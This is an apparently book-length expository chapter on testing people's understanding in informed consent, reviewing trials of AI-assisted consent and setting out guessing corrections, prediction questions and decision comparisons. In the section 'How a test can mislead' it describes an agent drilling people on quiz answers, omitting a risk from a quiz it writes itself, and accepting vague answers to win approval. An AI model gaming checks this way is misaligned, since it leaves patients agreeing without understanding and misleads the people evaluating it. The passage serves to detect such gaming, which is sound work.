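*Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel, 2004) reviewed 42 trials. Videos and other multimedia significantly improved understanding in only 3 of 12 trials, and better consent forms did so in 6 of 15. Longer conversations did so in 3 of 5, and the other two came close to a significant improvement. Testing people and correcting their errors worked in all five trials, but Flory and Emanuel suspected that some volunteers had just memorised the answers. They concluded that the most promising method was to have someone spend more time talking with each volunteer.

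A 2013 review by Adam Nishimura and colleagues, *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, covered 54 interventions. It found that longer discussions improved understanding, as did better consent forms when the reviewers pooled the results. Multimedia had no reliable effect.

Later results for digital tools are more encouraging, especially for interactive ones. Koliou and colleagues describe a review of consent to treatment in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved comprehension, as did all three forms of discussion that included teach-back or testing with feedback. They also cite a review of 58 trials, with 14,981 people considering elective surgery, in which decision aids improved knowledge and the quality of decisions. Effects on later recall, satisfaction and anxiety were less consistent. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim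 and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and also found mixed evidence on whether the knowledge lasts.

Counting successful trials is a crude method, since a small trial can easily miss a real improvement, and there were only three trials of teach-back and feedback. But the reviews agree that people learn more when somebody or something responds to what they have misunderstood. A conversational agent should be well suited to doing this.

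### Trials of AI-assisted consent

The September 2026 review by Dababneh and colleagues counts three randomised trials of AI-assisted consent in its text but labels four in its table. Only one of the four tested what patients understood.

*Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography*, a 2023 trial by Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues, compared the usual consent process with one supported by an early version of ChatGPT. The patients were about to have their first coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The ChatGPT group scored higher on a questionnaire about the risks (p < 0.001). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the p value does not show how large the improvement was. The two groups were about equally satisfied, so researchers who had asked only about satisfaction would have missed the difference.

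*Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice* (Chung, Sidhom and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 18 men considering a vasectomy. Nine used ChatGPT as well as seeing a clinician, and the other nine only saw a clinician. Clinicians rated the first group's understanding at 8.8 out of 10 and the second group's at 6.7, and the first group's visits were about three minutes shorter. With so few patients, the true difference in ratings could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about four points. The ratings are also clinicians' impressions, and a man who has just rehearsed the subject with a chatbot may sound better informed than he is.

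*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 60 patients awaiting a knee replacement, 55 of whom completed it. In one group, a doctor shortened each patient's question to 20 words or fewer, a colleague typed it into ChatGPT, and the doctor checked and explained the answer. Patients in this group were less anxious after giving consent than those who had only the surgeon's explanation (10.48 against 12.75 on a standard anxiety scale) and more satisfied with their preoperative education (4.22 out of 5 against 3.43). Gan and colleagues describe one of their questionnaires as assessing comprehension, but its single question had answers from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

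In a letter about the trial, *Comments on "ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty"*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the surgeons' experience may have affected how they interpreted ChatGPT's answers. The patients also knew which group they were in, which can influence how people rate their own anxiety.

The largest trial tested an AI-enabled decision aid, not a chatbot. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, analysed results from 129 people with advanced arthritis of the knee. All received the same educational material. One group also rated their preferences and got a machine-learning prediction of how surgery would turn out for them. That group scored 68.9 out of 100 on a measure of the decision process, against 48.8 for the others. They were also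 more likely to give the top ratings for shared decision-making and satisfaction. Because both groups received the same material, the trial provides little evidence about whether AI can teach patients the facts.

Dababneh and colleagues cite the trials by Aydin, Chung and Jayakumar as evidence that patients who used AI understood more, but only Aydin's trial supports that. Outcomes other than understanding can improve for bad reasons. A patient who never hears about paralysis will probably be calmer and perhaps more satisfied, and may leave the consultation sooner.

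Test scores and people's own sense of how much they understood sometimes agree. In *Alternative Means of Informed Consent in Cardiology*, Italian patients who watched a video before angiography scored higher on a test than patients who read a form, and they also felt that they understood more. The researchers could report this agreement only because they had measured the two separately.

Later studies have done little to fill the gap. Donner et al. (2025) let ChatGPT consult source documents during doctor-supervised consent discussions. The hallucination rate fell from 38 percent to 10 percent, but the patients reported how satisfied and how well informed they felt. A later trial of an AI decision aid for knee surgery, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, again used decision quality as its primary outcome, along with measures such as regret and conflict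 over the decision. Koliou and colleagues conclude that the evidence on language models in consent still comes mainly from simulations and document analyses.

Tests of the software alone cannot replace tests of the principal's understanding. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a chatbot, described in *RESPECT*, that answers questions about a research study. It refused 97 percent of the questions it should not have answered, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4, but it answered only 69 percent of the legitimate ones. Five members of the research team rated its answers highly, but Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it with research participants. They cite an earlier study in which models did well on medical tasks by themselves, yet members of the public who used them did not make better decisions.

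### Recall, corrected for guessing

Agents might not check understanding unless someone sets them up to do it. Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about six common cancer operations, and only one of the outputs checked whether the patient had understood (*Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*).

A developer can begin by testing recall of the material facts. The list already made for coverage scoring will serve, starting with the facts that could change the decision by themselves. Tomas's test would include this question:

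> Out of 100 people who have this operation, about how many end up paralysed?
>
> None · About 1 · About 10 · About 30

Some people will pick the right answer by luck. Suppose a group knows a proportion k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, and each question has m options. The proportion they get right, p, will be about

p = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

Solving for k gives the proportion they actually know:

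k = (p − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m)

If someone gets 70 percent right on four-option questions, k, the share they know, is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60 percent. On true-or-false questions, the same score would mean they know only 40 percent. Guessing affects published results too. In *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty*, patients judged seven statements true or false, so someone who knew nothing would score 3.5 on average by guessing.

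The correction for guessing is an estimate for a group. People who can rule out one or two options guess better than the formula assumes, and people with a firm misconception do worse. Adding an "I don't know" option reduces guessing, and asking for an answer in the person's own words nearly eliminates it.

As with coverage scores, developers should report each critical fact separately. If 170 of 200 patients choose the right figure for the risk of paralysis, the raw score is 85 percent and the corrected score is 80 percent. About 40 patients therefore did not know the risk, rather than the 30 implied by the raw score.

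Luck also affects who passes. On a six-question quiz with four options per question and a pass mark of five, a person who knows only three answers and guesses the rest has about a 16 percent chance of passing. With a second attempt, the chance rises to about 29 percent, even if they learn nothing in between. It would be higher still if the software showed them which answers to rule out. A second attempt should therefore use new questions about the same facts.

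### Predicting what happens next

People can remember a fact and miss its consequences. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90 percent of the factual questions right, whether they had watched a video or read a form. Only about 35 percent correctly answered the one question that required an inference. The video group's median score was high, at 11 out of 12, but a person would get that score by missing only the inference question. A single question is weak evidence, and this one may have been badly worded, but the gap is very large.

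An agent's principal needs to make inferences of this kind, because the agent will act on the answer. Before Nadia's agent closes the old booking account, she could be asked, "An insurer writes in two months and wants to see an appointment from last spring. The new system doesn't have it. Where could you get it?" If she says that the old service could look it up, she hasn't understood the erasure warning, even if she can recite it. Ruth could be asked a simpler question about her phone permission: "What is the most this could cost you before the agent has to ask again?" With a limit of £25 a month for twelve months, the answer is £300.

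The tester should write down in advance what counts as correct. If Nadia expects a bill of £190 and the true figure is £200, she understands the price. If she expects £120, she has forgotten the charge for extra bookings. A useful rule is to accept any prediction that would lead the person to the same decision as the true answer.

Developers can also run the action on a copy of the data and compare the outcome with both the principal's prediction and the agent's description. If Nadia predicts what the agent told her to expect and something else happens, she understood the agent, but its description was wrong.

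### Would full information change the decision?

A person may do well on tests of recall and prediction and still choose differently than they would have with better information. For example, the agent's summary might have mentioned a risk of paralysis only in passing, after four positive paragraphs. To detect this, a developer has to compare the decisions people make from the summary with those they make when better informed.

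Suppose a developer recruits 400 people with back pain and asks them to decide about a laminectomy as if a surgeon had offered it to them. The developer randomly assigns 200 of them to read the agent's summary. The other 200 read the surgeon's full letter and discuss it with an independent doctor. In the summary group, 24 people (12 percent) decline the operation. In the full-information group, 60 people (30 percent) decline, a gap of 18 percentage points.

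Another 400 people would produce a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates how much it would typically vary:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 7.8 points. It therefore runs from about 10 to 26 points.

Even a gap of 10 points would be serious. In the summary group, 88 percent accepted the operation. If fuller information only moves people towards refusing, about a fifth of those acceptances (18 of every 88) would have been refusals with it. An experiment can count the decisions many people actually make, whereas a court applying *Himes* has to imagine what one prudent patient would have decided.

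Small studies cannot support such a conclusion. With 20 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −7 to 43 points, so the developer could not tell whether there was any gap. The trial by Jayakumar and colleagues had a similar problem with real patients. In the group with personalised predictions, 23 percent had surgery, compared with 12 percent of the others. That difference could matter a great deal, but with 129 patients it could also have been chance.

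Before testing whether a summary is safe, a developer should decide how large a gap it would tolerate, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Finding no significant gap in a small study does not show this. Two groups of 200 are too small, because even if exactly 12 percent declined in both, the interval would extend 6.4 points each way. The developer would need at least 325 people in each group, and more in practice, because the two rates will rarely match exactly.

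Equal rates can also hide a problem. A summary that leaves out the physiotherapy study might lead some people with recent pain to accept surgery they would otherwise refuse, while an alarming tone deters as many people with long-standing pain. The developer should therefore compare the groups separately among the people for whom a particular fact matters most.

*Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly showed people either existing answers to common questions about clinical trials or new ones by GPT-4o. The researchers told the model that the goal was to encourage participation with positive evidence. A rise in volunteers after such answers would help recruitment, but it would be a warning sign for consent unless the volunteers understood the risks at least as well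 as people who read the existing answers.

Imagined decisions are easy to collect, but people may be braver about an operation they will never have. A test with real patients is more realistic, but it is acceptable only if everyone in the summary group gets the full information, and a chance to change their mind, before the operation.

### How a test can mislead

An agent that knows the quiz questions can coach people on the answers. Four of the six designs that Ma and colleagues tested highlighted the passages parents needed for the quiz. Highlighting is a sensible way to draw attention to important terms, but the scores are then weak evidence of whether parents understood the rest of the policy. The problem would be worse if a developer rewarded an agent for high quiz scores, because the agent could learn to drill people on "about 1 in 100" without explaining what it means. To detect coaching,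 the tester can keep a second set of questions, unseen by the agent, about the same facts. If people answer 90 percent of the familiar questions correctly but only 60 percent of the new ones, the agent has been teaching to the quiz.

Letting the agent write and mark the test is riskier. An agent that left the paralysis out of its summary will probably leave it out of the quiz too, and Tomas will get full marks. An agent that needs approval to finish its task also has a reason to accept a vague answer. Separate software should write the questions and mark the answers, with access to the source but not to the agent's summary.

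Language models can help test understanding. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of cancer trials. The questions agreed with human annotations more than 85 percent of the time, though the model made errors when it went beyond the form. Somebody should also include wrong answers in the marking to see how many pass. Suppose 20 of 100 people misunderstand the decision, and the marker passes six of them along with all 80 who understand. Then six of the 86 people who pass, or about 7 percent, do not understand what they are agreeing to.

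The choice of whom to test can bias the result. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, the comprehension survey went only to people who had agreed to join the study, so it missed anyone who understood the risks and declined. In the shoulder surgery trial, patients who had operations between April and August 2023 saw the video, and those who came later did not. Any other change at the hospital over that time could have affected the scores, a problem that random assignment avoids.

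Tests also use up the attention they are meant to measure. A one-minute check on each of thirty prompts a day would take the office manager half an hour, and she would soon learn to click through the checks as well.

Full information can be a flawed benchmark for decisions. *How effective are video animations for reducing anxiety and informing patients* (2026) notes that lengthy, complex or badly written information may deter people from engaging with it. Some people who read the surgeon's whole letter may decline because they are bewildered, and the gap between the groups would then make the summary look worse than it is. The tester should give both groups the recall test and ask everyone who declines why. If the people given the full letter know less than those given the summary, the letter is a poor benchmark, and presenting the same facts in stages, with time for questions, would be a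 better one.

### Whom to test, and what to do after a failure

The amount of testing should depend on what the person could lose, as the division of decisions between agent and principal does.

| Decision | Whom to test | How |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, a drug trial, or anything else with serious or permanent consequences | Everyone, before it goes ahead | Teach-back on each critical fact, with a human who can answer questions |
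| A standing permission for money, time or data | Everyone, when they give it and when they renew it | One prediction, such as the most it could cost |
| Routine approvals | A random sample, repeated after each major update | Recall, prediction and a comparison of decisions |
| Small actions that are easy to reverse | Nobody | The developer watches for complaints and reversals |

Renewal is a good time to ask again because people forget. Ruth may have known in January that her agent could commit her to £300 and forgotten it by December.

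Testing a sample of users shows how well the agent explains things in general, but not whether a particular person understood, so it is not enough for surgery. Even if nobody in a random sample of 200 misunderstands a fact, the true rate of misunderstanding could be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 15,000 people in every million users. The sample should include enough older people, people who read with difficulty and people using a second language for the developer to report each group's results separately. Dababneh and colleagues warn that these groups, who already have the most trouble with consent, may benefit least from AI consent tools.

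When somebody fails the test, the agent should first try a different explanation, since repeating the same paragraph rarely helps. It might replace a percentage with a picture of 100 people, or the clause about notice with a date in the calendar, and then ask a new question. If the person is still wrong about a critical fact, a human should take over. Some of the tools that Goldschmitt and colleagues reviewed let patients ask for a human themselves. In one, a button marked "I don't understand this" alerts a doctor, and another marked "I feel worried" alerts a nurse.

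Ma and colleagues did not let parents consent if they failed the second quiz. That is reasonable for a learning app, which a child can do without. A hospital that did the same might deny a patient an operation he needs because he forgot how long he must avoid driving. A wrong answer should delay the decision only if it concerns a critical fact, and only until somebody has explained that fact properly. If the patient still cannot understand it after a human has explained it patiently, a clinician should assess whether he has the capacity to decide, since a failed quiz is not enough to determine that.

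When many people fail the same question, the problem is usually the explanation or the question itself. If 40 of 200 people wrongly answer a question about the risk of paralysis, the developer should check the question's wording and then fix the summary. It should also find the people who have already made a decision based on that summary, so that those still waiting for surgery can hear about the risk and decide again.
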